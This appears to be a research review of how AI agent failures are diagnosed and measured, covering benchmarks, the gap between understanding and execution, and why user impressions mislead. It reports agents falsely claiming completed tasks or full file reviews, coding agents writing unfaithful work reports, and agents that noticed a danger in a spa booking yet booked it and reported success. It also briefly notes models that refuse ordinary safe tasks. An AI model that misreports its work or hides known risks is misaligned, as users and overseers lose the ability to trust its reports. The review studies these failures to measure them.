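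Replay requires an environment that testers can restore exactly, so many collections rely on judgement instead. Their instructions to judges differ. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its model judge to prefer the step that introduced an error over later steps that repeat it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) breaks ties in favour of the step that first makes recovery difficult, even if the agent went wrong earlier. In *ReCast* (2026), three model judges each chose the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs and two agreed on 346, which left 384 (26 percent) for manual review.

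Zhao and colleagues record three points in each failed run rather than one. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12, and had shown a visible sign of failure by about step 16. The runs had a median length of 27 steps. The researchers call a run past recovery if the agent never recovered after that point, which doesn't prove that recovery was impossible.

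### The model, the harness, the tools or the test

The model is the likely cause of a failure if it had the right information in its input and acted against it. If the harness removed that information, or a tool returned something false, a more careful model might have failed too.

Changing one part at a time gives stronger evidence of what causes failures. On the same Terminal-Bench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19 percent in a harness called MiniSWE and 40 percent in one called Terminus2. Something in MiniSWE evidently suited the model badly, but someone who saw only the MiniSWE runs might have blamed the model. Zhao and colleagues' collection leaves out most failures of the surrounding software. Of 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of the test equipment and harness, and the team didn't annotate those runs.

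Zhong and colleagues identified the harness as a cause of damage more often than the model, partly because they count a harness as a cause if it failed to prevent the damage, even when the model chose the action. For example, some harnesses block the usual command for deleting files but not a line of Python that does the same thing. Improving such a harness would limit the harm without making the agent better at the task.

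Before attributing failures to agents, Canale and Soulis checked their test on 720 generated tasks and confirmed that a program with the known solution always passed and that doing nothing always failed. Mishra and colleagues found that the simulated user in τ-bench tends to depart from its scenario late in long conversations.

### Which remedies work

Some failures have fairly direct remedies, which researchers have tested against a comparison.

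| Failure | Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction drops the user's rule | Store rules separately and add them to every summary | 17% of rules kept on average | Over 90% kept |
| Agent deletes emails after compaction | Repeat the rule in the next message | 30 of 100 sessions | 13 of 100 sessions |
| Agent doesn't notice that a command did damage | List changed files after each command and allow undo | Undid the damage in none of 11 tasks | Undid it in 8 of 11 tasks |

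When Wang and colleagues tested the separate store for rules on chats, tool use and research, agents followed the rules 93.4 to 96.3 percent of the time. The 17 percent average comes mostly from small open models and simple methods of shortening text. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98 percent of the rules on one kind of conversation but only 6.7 percent on another. Saving the whole conversation to a file didn't raise benchmark scores in Salle and colleagues' experiments, although it seems a more complete solution. An agent has no reason to search the file unless it knows something is missing.

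The list of changed files comes from Zhong and colleagues' own file system, YoloFS. They asked Claude Code to do routine jobs with commands that secretly caused damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. Without the list, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of 11 tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With the list, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, the agent accepted that a deployment script had deleted the source folder. YoloFS still held those changes back until the user approved them. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to notice than in a large project.

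Another model can watch for mistakes while the agent works. Canale and Soulis let this supervisor replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the success rate of runs that were heading for failure by 45.5 percentage points and interfered with only two of 25 runs that were going well. The agents it supervised were small models, whose mistakes may be easier to catch. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could read the whole failed run first, but by only 30.6 when it had to intervene live, often because it stepped in too early.

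Supervisors also need the task's requirements. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and flag those already past recovery. It caught 18.2 percent of these runs when given only the task's name and 28.8 percent when also given the core requirements. For runs in which the agent had neglected a stated requirement, the share caught rose from 3 to 22 percent.

Mishra and colleagues built IRMA to reduce how often agents on τ-bench forget policy rules or choose the wrong tools. Before the agent acts, IRMA repeats the customer's earlier messages and adds the relevant rules and a short list of suitable tools. They report that it improved GPT-4o's pass^5 by 12.7 percent over ordinary tool calling. GPT-4o's average success rate rose only from 51.4 to 52.75 percent, so IRMA mainly improved consistency.

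Adding all these aids can also lower success. With Qwen3-14B, IRMA raised success on the airline tasks from 14.0 to 36.4 percent, but with Qwen3-32B it lowered success on the shop tasks from 35.0 to 26.9 percent. Saeidi and colleagues instead examined each model's failures and added only the aids that matched them, which raised Qwen3-32B's success on the shop tasks to 40.5 percent. The aids ran on a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which may account for some of the gain over ordinary tool calling. IRMA's aids used the same larger model, so it does not account for the advantage over IRMA.

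## Testing understanding and execution in the same agent

To find out whether an agent misunderstood a request or failed to carry it out, researchers can test understanding and execution on the same request. After the agent reads the request, they copy its session into two branches. In one branch, they ask what the request requires. In the other, the agent does the task without seeing the question or the answer. In the Thursday flight example, one copy of the agent would say whether a baggage fee counts towards the customer's 50 dollars, and the other would change her booking. The branches have to be separate because the question can remind the agent of the fee.

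Each attempt then falls into one of four groups.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Understood and carried out | Understood but not carried out |
| Wrong answer | Luck, or a poor question | Probably misunderstood |

The two averages alone don't determine the size of each group. If an agent answers 90 percent of the questions correctly and completes 60 percent of the tasks, then it answers correctly but fails the task in 30 to 40 percent of its attempts. The share is 30 percent if the agent answered correctly on every task it completed, and 40 percent if it answered correctly on every task it failed.

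Some researchers call this combination the knowing-doing gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a model that can describe the right solution, or even write out the right algorithm, but can't execute it correctly.

### Three rules for every task

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct test of this kind. Its benchmark has 110 tasks in web applications and on a computer desktop, and 50 in which the agent controls a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Each task has a goal and three alternative rules for reaching it.

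| Goal | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite three customers' notifications | First letter lower case, the rest capitals | First letter capital, the rest lower case | Every word in title case |
| Open a safe cell on each Minesweeper board | Lowest sum of neighbouring clues | Most unopened neighbours | Closest to the upper-left corner |
| Load four blocks into a box in order | Red, yellow, blue, green | Red, green, blue, yellow | Green, blue, yellow, red |

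The agent gets one of three rules, either as text or as a video of someone following it without stating it. A program then checks the final state against that rule. Because the rules require different behaviour in the same situation, an agent that acts from habit can satisfy at most one of them.

Liu and colleagues also gave three models the goal but not the rule for 54 of the tasks. The models completed 2.7 to 8.1 percent of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were lucky. For instance, one model opened the first safe Minesweeper cell in reading order, which happened to be the right one on all three boards. Success therefore nearly always depends on the rule, so it makes sense to test whether the agent knew it.

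On the full set, with text rules, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 81.8 percent of the computer tasks and 26.0 percent of the robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 75.5 and 24.0 percent. None of the other four models exceeded 35.5 percent on the computer tasks or 12.0 percent on the robot tasks.

### How often GPT-6 Astra knew the rule and failed

Liu and colleagues measured the gap between understanding and execution on the same 54 tasks (37 computer and 17 robot), using video rules and all three versions of each rule. After the agent had watched the video and before its first action, they asked it a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate branch. GPT-6 Astra identified the rule in 97.3 percent of the 111 computer runs and 98.0 percent of the 51 robot runs, but succeeded in only 57.7 percent of the computer runs and 19.6 percent of the robot runs.

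| | Computer runs (111) | Robot runs (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule identified | 108 | 50 |
| Task completed | 64 | 10 |
| Rule identified, task failed | 44 to 47 (40–42%) | 40 to 41 (78–80%) |

On the computer tasks, there were 108 correct answers, 64 successes and 47 failures, so between 44 and 47 of the correct answers came from runs that failed. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, answered every robot question correctly but completed only 3 of the 51 robot runs. Across both kinds of task, the three models identified the rule but failed in 53 to 69 percent of runs.

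With 111 runs, the margin of error on the 40 percent is about nine points either way, and probably more because three runs share each task. Each combination of task and rule was run only once, so the gap may include some failures that the agent would have avoided on another attempt.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the rule. Astra completed 18 of the 37 computer tasks under rule A, 18 under rule B and 28 under rule C. It misidentified the rule only three times in total, so at least seven of the ten additional failures under rule A, compared with rule C, came after it had identified the rule correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that some rules conflict with a model's habits or lack any cue on the screen. In the number puzzle 2048, models did much better with rules that match the usual aims of the game than with one that required them to keep the largest tile in a corner. When labeling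 the difficulty of programming problems, models followed a rule based on the number of examples shown more often than one based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even.

### Recognising a rule in a list

Choosing the right rule from a list is easier than working it out unaided. Lucky guesses matter little, because even with four options an agent would have to know about 96 percent of the rules to score 97.3. The bigger problem is that the options give hints. For example, an agent might notice only that the person in the video changed some capital letters. Given a list of possible formats, it could pick title case by comparing each option with what it had seen. The copy of the agent that does the task has no list and might capitalise only the first word. It would then have failed because it never fully worked out the rule, even though the copy with the list answered correctly.

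The runs with text rules provide a check on understanding that doesn't depend on the questions. Under rule C, Astra completed 75.5 percent of all 110 computer tasks when a text stated the rule outright and 77.3 percent with video, which suggests that its failures did not often come from only half understanding the video. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 23.6 percent with text and 14.5 percent with video, so working out the rule was an obstacle for that model, though a smaller one than everything else the tasks required.

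Questions can also make an agent's understanding look worse than it is. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked models which tools a task needed without letting them do the task, then compared their answers with the tools they used when they did it. Some tasks needed an outside tool, for example to fetch live data, while others, such as translating a text, needed none. The scores measure how closely the tools a model named or used match the correct set, with 100 for a perfect match.

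| Model | Tools needed: named, used | No tools needed: named, used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 98.7, 57.3 | 8.0, 45.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 97.7, 97.2 | 24.6, 18.9 |
| GPT-5 | 96.6, 81.5 | 94.2, 58.5 |

On tasks that needed tools, the ordinary Qwen model named the right ones almost every time but often failed to use them, while the reasoning version showed almost no gap between naming and using them. On tasks that needed no tools, the ordinary model was much better at acting correctly than at answering which tools were needed. Perhaps asking a model which tools are needed prompts it to name some. Someone who saw only the tasks that needed no tools would conclude that the ordinary model executes tasks better than it understands them.

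Agents can also succeed at a task without understanding it. On 13 of the ICLWorld computer tasks, Liu and colleagues tested agents in the exact situation the video showed and in a new one under the same rule. The four weaker models succeeded in 84.6 percent of runs in the original situation and 46.2 percent in the new one. They had evidently copied many of the demonstrated actions without learning the rule behind them.

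### Everything else that counts as execution

In the ICLWorld results, "execution" covers everything after the question. The agent has to find things on the screen, plan the work, apply the rule, operate the interface and decide when it has finished. In the medium and hard computer tasks, the rule affects only part of a longer job, so a run can fail for unrelated reasons. Astra's success with video rules fell from 88.9 percent on easy tasks to 62.2 percent on hard ones. About 27 percent of its failed computer runs earned partial credit for steps that involved the rule, so in those runs it applied the rule correctly at least once and made a mistake elsewhere. In the rest, it either applied the rule wrongly or never reached the steps that involved it.

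*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) suggests that poor planning causes some of these failures. It tested a model on ALFWorld's household chores and found that the model read the current state almost perfectly but often chose the wrong action. Telling the model its next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, a gain that extra facts about the situation did not produce. Sinha and colleagues removed planning from their test entirely, and models still failed at long sequences of simple steps, so poor planning can't be the only cause.

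Knowing when to stop is another separate skill. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical surroundings, two models brought about the required state in 40.4 and 39.9 percent of tasks. Their official success rates were 37.1 and 17.4 percent. The second model's rate was much lower because it often failed to end the task properly after completing it.

The robot tasks add physical difficulty. The agent sees three camera views and moves each arm by pressing buttons on a control panel to set how far it moves and how much it turns. The software never gives the agent the objects' locations. In one run, Astra had the right order for loading four blocks into a box and picked up the correct block first. The block didn't settle into its place, and Astra gave up after repeatedly trying to grasp it again. Astra ended 76 percent of its failed robot runs by giving up, which suggests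 that it usually detected the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared an unfinished task done, in 56 percent of its failed runs. Because of the added physical difficulty, the robot figure of about 80 percent is a poor guide to agents that work only with software, and the 40 percent on computer tasks is more relevant to an airline.

Faulty checks could also inflate the gap. Dong and colleagues found that 15 percent of the failures they audited on other benchmarks were really successes. If the same were true of Astra's computer failures, the share of runs in which it knew the rule but failed would drop to about a third. The true correction is probably smaller, because a person completed every version of every ICLWorld task through the same interface before release, confirming that the checker accepted a correct solution.

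Other robots fail mainly because they pick the wrong thing to do. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained specifically to turn camera images and instructions into movements, and scored separately whether the robot went for the right object or action and whether it then completed the movement. The best model, π0.5, averaged 55.7 percent for intent and 53.0 percent for execution, so it lost 44 points by attempting the wrong thing and fewer than three more by failing to complete the movement. In one kind of scene, swapping the objects' positions lowered its intent score from 99.1 to 45.5 percent. Guo and colleagues deliberately used simple objects and familiar movements, which keeps physical errors rare, and they inferred intent from the robot's movements instead of asking about it. Still, their results show that the large gap in ICLWorld doesn't hold for all robots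 and depends on the model and on how hard the test makes each part.

Execution is also hard for these robots when the instructions are clear. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave similar models commands that specified every action, object and destination. The robots were more reliable when they received the same commands one at a time than all at once.

### Seeing a problem and confirming anyway

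Agents that operate software can fail even when they have written down the fact that should stop them. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which two pages, each harmless alone, together show that a booking would be dangerous. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, and according to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A sensible assistant would stop, ask, or choose the safe session the site also offers. Two people who reviewed a sample of the tasks never said they would make the harmful booking as requested.

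Each task also has a safe version, in which the water is at 32 °C, and a version in which the user states the danger in one sentence of the instruction. The table gives the range across the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested, excluding those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Danger spread over two pages | Harmful booking in 17.5–91.6% of runs |
| Danger stated by the user | Harmful booking in 1.1–22.0% of runs |
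| Safe twin | Task completed in 91.8–99.6% of runs |

The agents could therefore make bookings, and they usually declined the dangerous one when the user spelled out the problem. They also opened the page containing the decisive facts in at least 99.3 percent of the runs where the task led to it. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the same pages and asked whether to go ahead, the models objected.

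That question, like the list of rules in ICLWorld, helps the model. It puts the relevant pages together and raises the subject of safety. The agents' own writing during the task is better evidence, because nobody prompted it. In 81 to 87 percent of the harmful runs by one DeepSeek model, the agent's reasoning mentioned the conflict before it confirmed the booking. For the other reasoning models examined, the figure was 50 to 69 percent. The agents then reported success without telling the user about the problem.

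Declining would have taken less work than booking, so neither a robot arm nor a long plan got in the way here. Mei Lin had not accepted the risk, and the agent should at least have mentioned it, even if it was deferring to the colleague, who may have known about the pregnancy. The warning stopped agents far more often when it appeared in the user's instruction than when the same sentence appeared on a page they read during the task. Agents may treat the instruction as something they have to obey and the pages as material to work with.

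Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made the harmful booking in at most 3.6 percent of runs. Three of the five configurations achieved this partly by doing less, completing only 24.2 to 65.5 percent of the matching safe tasks. In contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol at its low effort setting made the harmful booking in 3.6 percent of runs and completed 83.6 percent of the safe tasks. A strong model can therefore mostly close this particular gap without refusing ordinary work.

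### Comparing beliefs with moves

Another way to measure the gap is to estimate what a model believes from its internal activity. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a maze drawn with text characters on a nine-by-nine grid. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole maze at every step and chose to move left, right, up or down. The study covers 3,194 moves.

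The researchers trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's position and the status of the key and door from its internal activity. They also estimated how much the model valued each position by finding the values that best explained its moves. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move, given the estimated belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

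Suppose the probe gives a 70 percent chance that the model places itself in one cell and a 30 percent chance that it places itself in another. Moving right is worth 5 from the first cell and 1 from the second, for an expected value of 3.8. Moving up is worth 2 from the first and 4 from the second, for an expected value of 2.6. The gap is 1.2 if the model moves up and zero if it moves right.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. On positions that the probes hadn't seen in training, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning narrows the gap by making the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, rather than by making the beliefs more precise. After reasoning, the probes identified the exact cell 13.1 percent of the time, down from 34.8 percent.

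Part of the drop may come from how the gap is calculated. If the belief in the example changed to 50–50, both moves would have an expected value of 3 and the gap would vanish, even if the model still moved up. A vaguer belief tends to make the moves look more alike. A broader measure in the study, which also counts the value lost through not knowing the position, fell much less, from 0.681 to 0.582 overall and from 0.700 to 0.670 on the unseen positions. The estimated values are also not very reliable. Before reasoning, they predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves in new positions, compared with 25 percent for picking one of four directions at random. The researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

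Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model directly and found three cases in which it correctly said that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. This is the clearest kind of mismatch, but they picked those cases from known failures, so the cases don't show how common it is. In a larger set of questions, they tracked the model's preferred move while it reasoned. It switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it answered all six questions about the maze correctly. The questions covered the neighbouring walls, the key and the door, so a model could answer them all correctly without knowing the way to the goal.

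The model's answers weren't always stable. When asked whether the key was in a neighbouring cell, it was right 67.4 percent of the time using its single most likely answer and 97.0 percent of the time using the most common of ten answers. Scoring one answer per question can therefore underestimate a model's knowledge, and scoring one run per task can overestimate or underestimate its ability.

The study tested one model in one maze. Probes show only that information is present in the model, and the model may not use it to choose a move. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and describe the maze as a proof of concept.

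### A mismatch caused by the measuring software

Software that misreads an agent's reasoning can create a false gap between what the agent decides and what it does. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the decision each one stated in its reasoning with the action it took. A simple program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and treated the last one as the decision. By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5's action differed from its stated decision 26.4 percent of the time. When Wang instead read the decision from a separate labelled line that the model had to write, the figure was 0.7 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it dropped from 22.0 to 1.8 percent.

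Most of the apparent mismatch came from the search program. Players weigh several options, so a response like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions both calling and raising. The program often picked the wrong action, and it found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

ICLWorld avoids this problem by using multiple-choice answers and checking the final state. Wang's result still matters for studies that infer an agent's understanding from its free text, including SEAM's findings about written reasoning. But 0.7 percent is close to the best we could expect from an agent, because the labelled line comes just before the action and the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. In a longer task, an agent that notes a customer's 50-dollar limit at the start has to apply it many steps later.

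Even in poker, Haiku sometimes reasoned correctly and then made the wrong decision. In a separate test, Wang told Haiku to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify a bet, the rule for choosing an action, and its decision. In about a third of the errors that Wang could classify, the estimates were reasonable and the rule was right, but the decision didn't follow from them. In one case, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42 percent when it needed only 16.7 percent. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised, but it only called, saying its hand was marginal. Of 218 such errors, 99.5 percent were too cautious, which difficulty comparing numbers wouldn't explain.

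Haiku made these errors in 13.9 percent of its decisions, and in 6.8 percent when Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically. They were rarer in DeepSeek-Reasoner, making up 8.4 percent of the errors that Wang could classify. The gap between understanding and execution therefore depends on what counts as understanding. If being able to state a rule is enough, Haiku often failed to carry out what it understood. But it carried out its decisions almost perfectly, so its errors came before execution if understanding means reaching the right decision.

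### Alexa+ as an everyday case

Alexa+ is Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, rebuilt on language models. Most reviewers who tried it with lights, locks and other household devices found it easier to talk to. Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* praises it for understanding natural phrasing and accepting several requests in one sentence. *The smart home never quite worked. Now it’s getting an AI reboot*, a New York Times column republished by The Indian Express, reports that Alexa+ sped up parts of setting up a smart home but that some features didn't work.

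Futurism's *Amazon's New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess* collects earlier complaints from 2025. A reviewer for The Verge found that Alexa+ recognised looser requests to lock doors or adjust the thermostat, but she couldn't get it to control her bathroom fan properly. It also told her it couldn't make coffee, although she had connected it to a coffee machine. The journalist Kevin Roose asked it to cancel an alarm, a command he reckoned he had given about a thousand times, and got no response.

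These accounts are consistent with an assistant that understands more than it can reliably do, but they don't prove it. The fan may have had a faulty connection, and an assistant that stays silent may not have heard the command. Alexa+'s claim that it couldn't make coffee looks more like a mistake about its own tools, similar to those that Li, Yue and colleagues measured. To separate these causes, a tester would need a record of how Alexa+ interpreted each request and which command it then sent to the device.

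## Why users' impressions are a poor measure of capability

The Alexa+ reviewers judged the assistant the way most people judge an agent, by giving it some tasks and noticing what went wrong. This impression rests on a few attempts at tasks the users chose. It also depends on the agent's replies, which can suggest that the work is finished when it isn't, and users may discover an error weeks later or never. They may also assume that an agent that did one task well can do a different one.

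### Ten successes in a row

Suppose an agent changes ten flights for a frequent traveller without a mistake. At 95 percent confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, since an agent that fails that often would get all ten right about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10).

An agent that fails one task in five will, by chance, complete all of the first ten tasks for about 11 percent of its users. People who read users' posts about the agent will expect too much if these lucky users are the most likely to recommend it, or too little if disappointed users post more.

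The calculation also assumes that all ten flights were changed correctly. If the traveller overlooked one wrong booking, the highest failure rate consistent with her record rises from 26 to 39 percent.

### Users choose the tasks

Suppose an agent completes 95 percent of flight changes without baggage and 50 percent of those with it. A traveller who requests equal numbers of both sees it succeed 72.5 percent of the time. After a few failures, she starts handling the changes with baggage herself, and then sees it succeed 95 percent of the time. The agent seems to have improved by more than 20 percentage points only because she has stopped giving it the harder tasks.

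Her impression is accurate for the tasks she still gives the agent, and she is sensible to give it only those. But it would mislead a friend who always travels with a suitcase. It could also become too pessimistic, because she no longer asks the agent to deal with bags and so wouldn't find out if a new model fixed the baggage problem.

### False reports of completion

After an agent finishes, the user usually sees its account of the work, not the final state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines a false success as an agent claiming to have completed a task that it failed. To find these cases, Advani searched the last messages of 1,730 failed τ²-bench conversations, by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, for phrases such as "successfully" or "all set". The results matched human labels in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

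| Setting | Failures that ended in a false claim | Estimated share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 45% | 11% |
| Shop | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column, calculated from Advani's counts, matters more to a user, who doesn't know which conversations failed. Its figures are correct only if every successful conversation ended with a claim of success. If some didn't, a larger share of the claims was false.

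Advani suggests that false claims are rarer in the telecom tasks because the customer can see whether the phone works, although those tasks also differ from the others in other ways. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps such as email and payments, agents using older models such as GPT-4o reported success in 75.8 percent of the failed runs that Advani analysed.

False reports remain common with newer models, at least when the work is tedious and hard to check. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, such as a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results, yet agents still skipped at least one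 file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The table shows the results for four of the 12 models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Saw part of every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
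| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Across all 12 models, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and saw part of every file in only 366. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, more than half of such claims were false. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had seen part of every file.

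Reviewing files probably leads to more false reports than most work, since a skipped file leaves no visible sign. But false reports are also common in ordinary programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents did, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24 percent). This is not the rate of failed tasks, because a report can describe a working program and still misstate how the agent tested it.

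In one session, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user complained.

Yang and colleagues also traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time. These cases include only errors that users noticed. When nobody restarts the server, the user doesn't discover that the database is broken and still has a good impression of the agent.

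An agent's reports can also make it look less capable than it is. In *Done, But Not Sure*, one model reached the required state in 399 attempts but never reported that it had finished in 201 of them. A user waiting for a message would have counted those 201 attempts as failures.

### Satisfied customers, failed tasks

Companies often choose between agents by having people or language models rate their conversations. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether such ratings show which tasks succeeded. Three people independently rated 150 τ²-bench conversations without knowing the outcomes. Agents had failed the customer's task in 57.5 percent of the conversations rated satisfactory, compared with 57.3 percent of all 150, so a satisfactory rating did not indicate whether the task had succeeded. Ratings for respect, clarity and helpfulness were no more informative.

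Language models did better when they could see what the agent had done. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2 percent of the tasks failed.

| Evidence the model judge saw | Failures among conversations it rated well |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 32.7% |
| The conversation, the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls | 20.0% |

The two judges also followed different instructions, so access to the records may not explain the whole difference. But someone who reads only the conversation has little chance of spotting a booking that was never made. In another experiment, Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately weakened an agent, for instance by cutting off its replies. Its success rate fell from 66 to 5 percent, while satisfaction barely changed. A conversation that stopped in the middle of the task received the highest human rating of any weakened version, 4.6 out of 7.

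Confident wording may be part of the reason. Advani found that model judges were more likely to consider a task complete when the agent's messages contained words such as "successfully", whether or not it was complete. Given one false success and one real one, even with the full task specification, the best judge would have told them apart at most 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People may be harder to fool than these models, but the panel in *GAUGE* didn't do well either.

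Its three raters, however, read conversations with a simulated user and were not waiting for a refund themselves. A real customer might lower her rating a week later if she checked her bank account and found no refund. Ratings may be more informative when they come from the person with the problem. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of voice assistants, reports a correlation of 0.87 between satisfaction and the share of task steps completed, which it calls moderate but which is high by most standards. Even so, one assistant that completed 64.1 percent of the steps scored slightly lower for satisfaction than another that completed 61.2 percent.

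Ratings can also put agents in the wrong order. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 9.61 for achieving the goal of a conversation and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 9.54. But Luna's resulting plan was feasible and matched what had been said in 52.08 percent of cases, compared with 82.50 percent for Gemini.

### Extrapolating from one answer to another

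Users can't try an agent on every task, so they guess how it will do on new tasks from how it did on the ones they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, introduced a way to measure these guesses. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule people follow when they see a model's answer to one question and form a belief about its answer to another.

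Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates, covering subjects from law to arithmetic. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well when people's beliefs would change. It predicted a change after 46 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of right ones.

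People often guessed wrong about what the model could do because its abilities didn't fit the pattern they expected. In one case, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players swapping positions on a football team, which made people more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got the second question wrong.

A more capable model may serve its users worse if they overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it always succeeds. If she assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of problems from the three subjects, it fails a third of the time.

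To test for this in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. The score for one question is yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and b is the person's belief that it will be correct. The weight α sets how much wrong answers count, and it corresponds to needing a confidence of α/(1 + α) before using the model. They averaged the scores and scaled them so that perfect beliefs score 1.

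| Confidence needed | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when a user needed 99 percent confidence. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for that ranking is thin, because the scores at 99 percent are very close, rest on 500 sampled pairs and use beliefs predicted by the small language model. The low scores are more informative than the ranking. At 99 percent, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of getting those right.

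*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with the tasks that people find hard. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success was unrelated to the share of people who got a problem wrong. But participants' forecasts of its success fell by about 3 points for each 10-percentage-point increase in that share.

Experience didn't fully correct this. In another of their experiments, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems, which would solve 72 percent overall. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for everything, which would solve 66 percent. When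 the researchers presented it as a black box, 15 percent did.

People also carry their beliefs about an AI from one kind of task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. Someone who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified.

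Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a similarly weak response to errors. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Someone who expected the same success rate and cared only about the average payoff would bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents. Dislike of risk, or doubts about their own instructions to the tool, could explain why people bid so little after one error, but the average bid was only 6 cents lower when the success rate was 40 percentage points lower.

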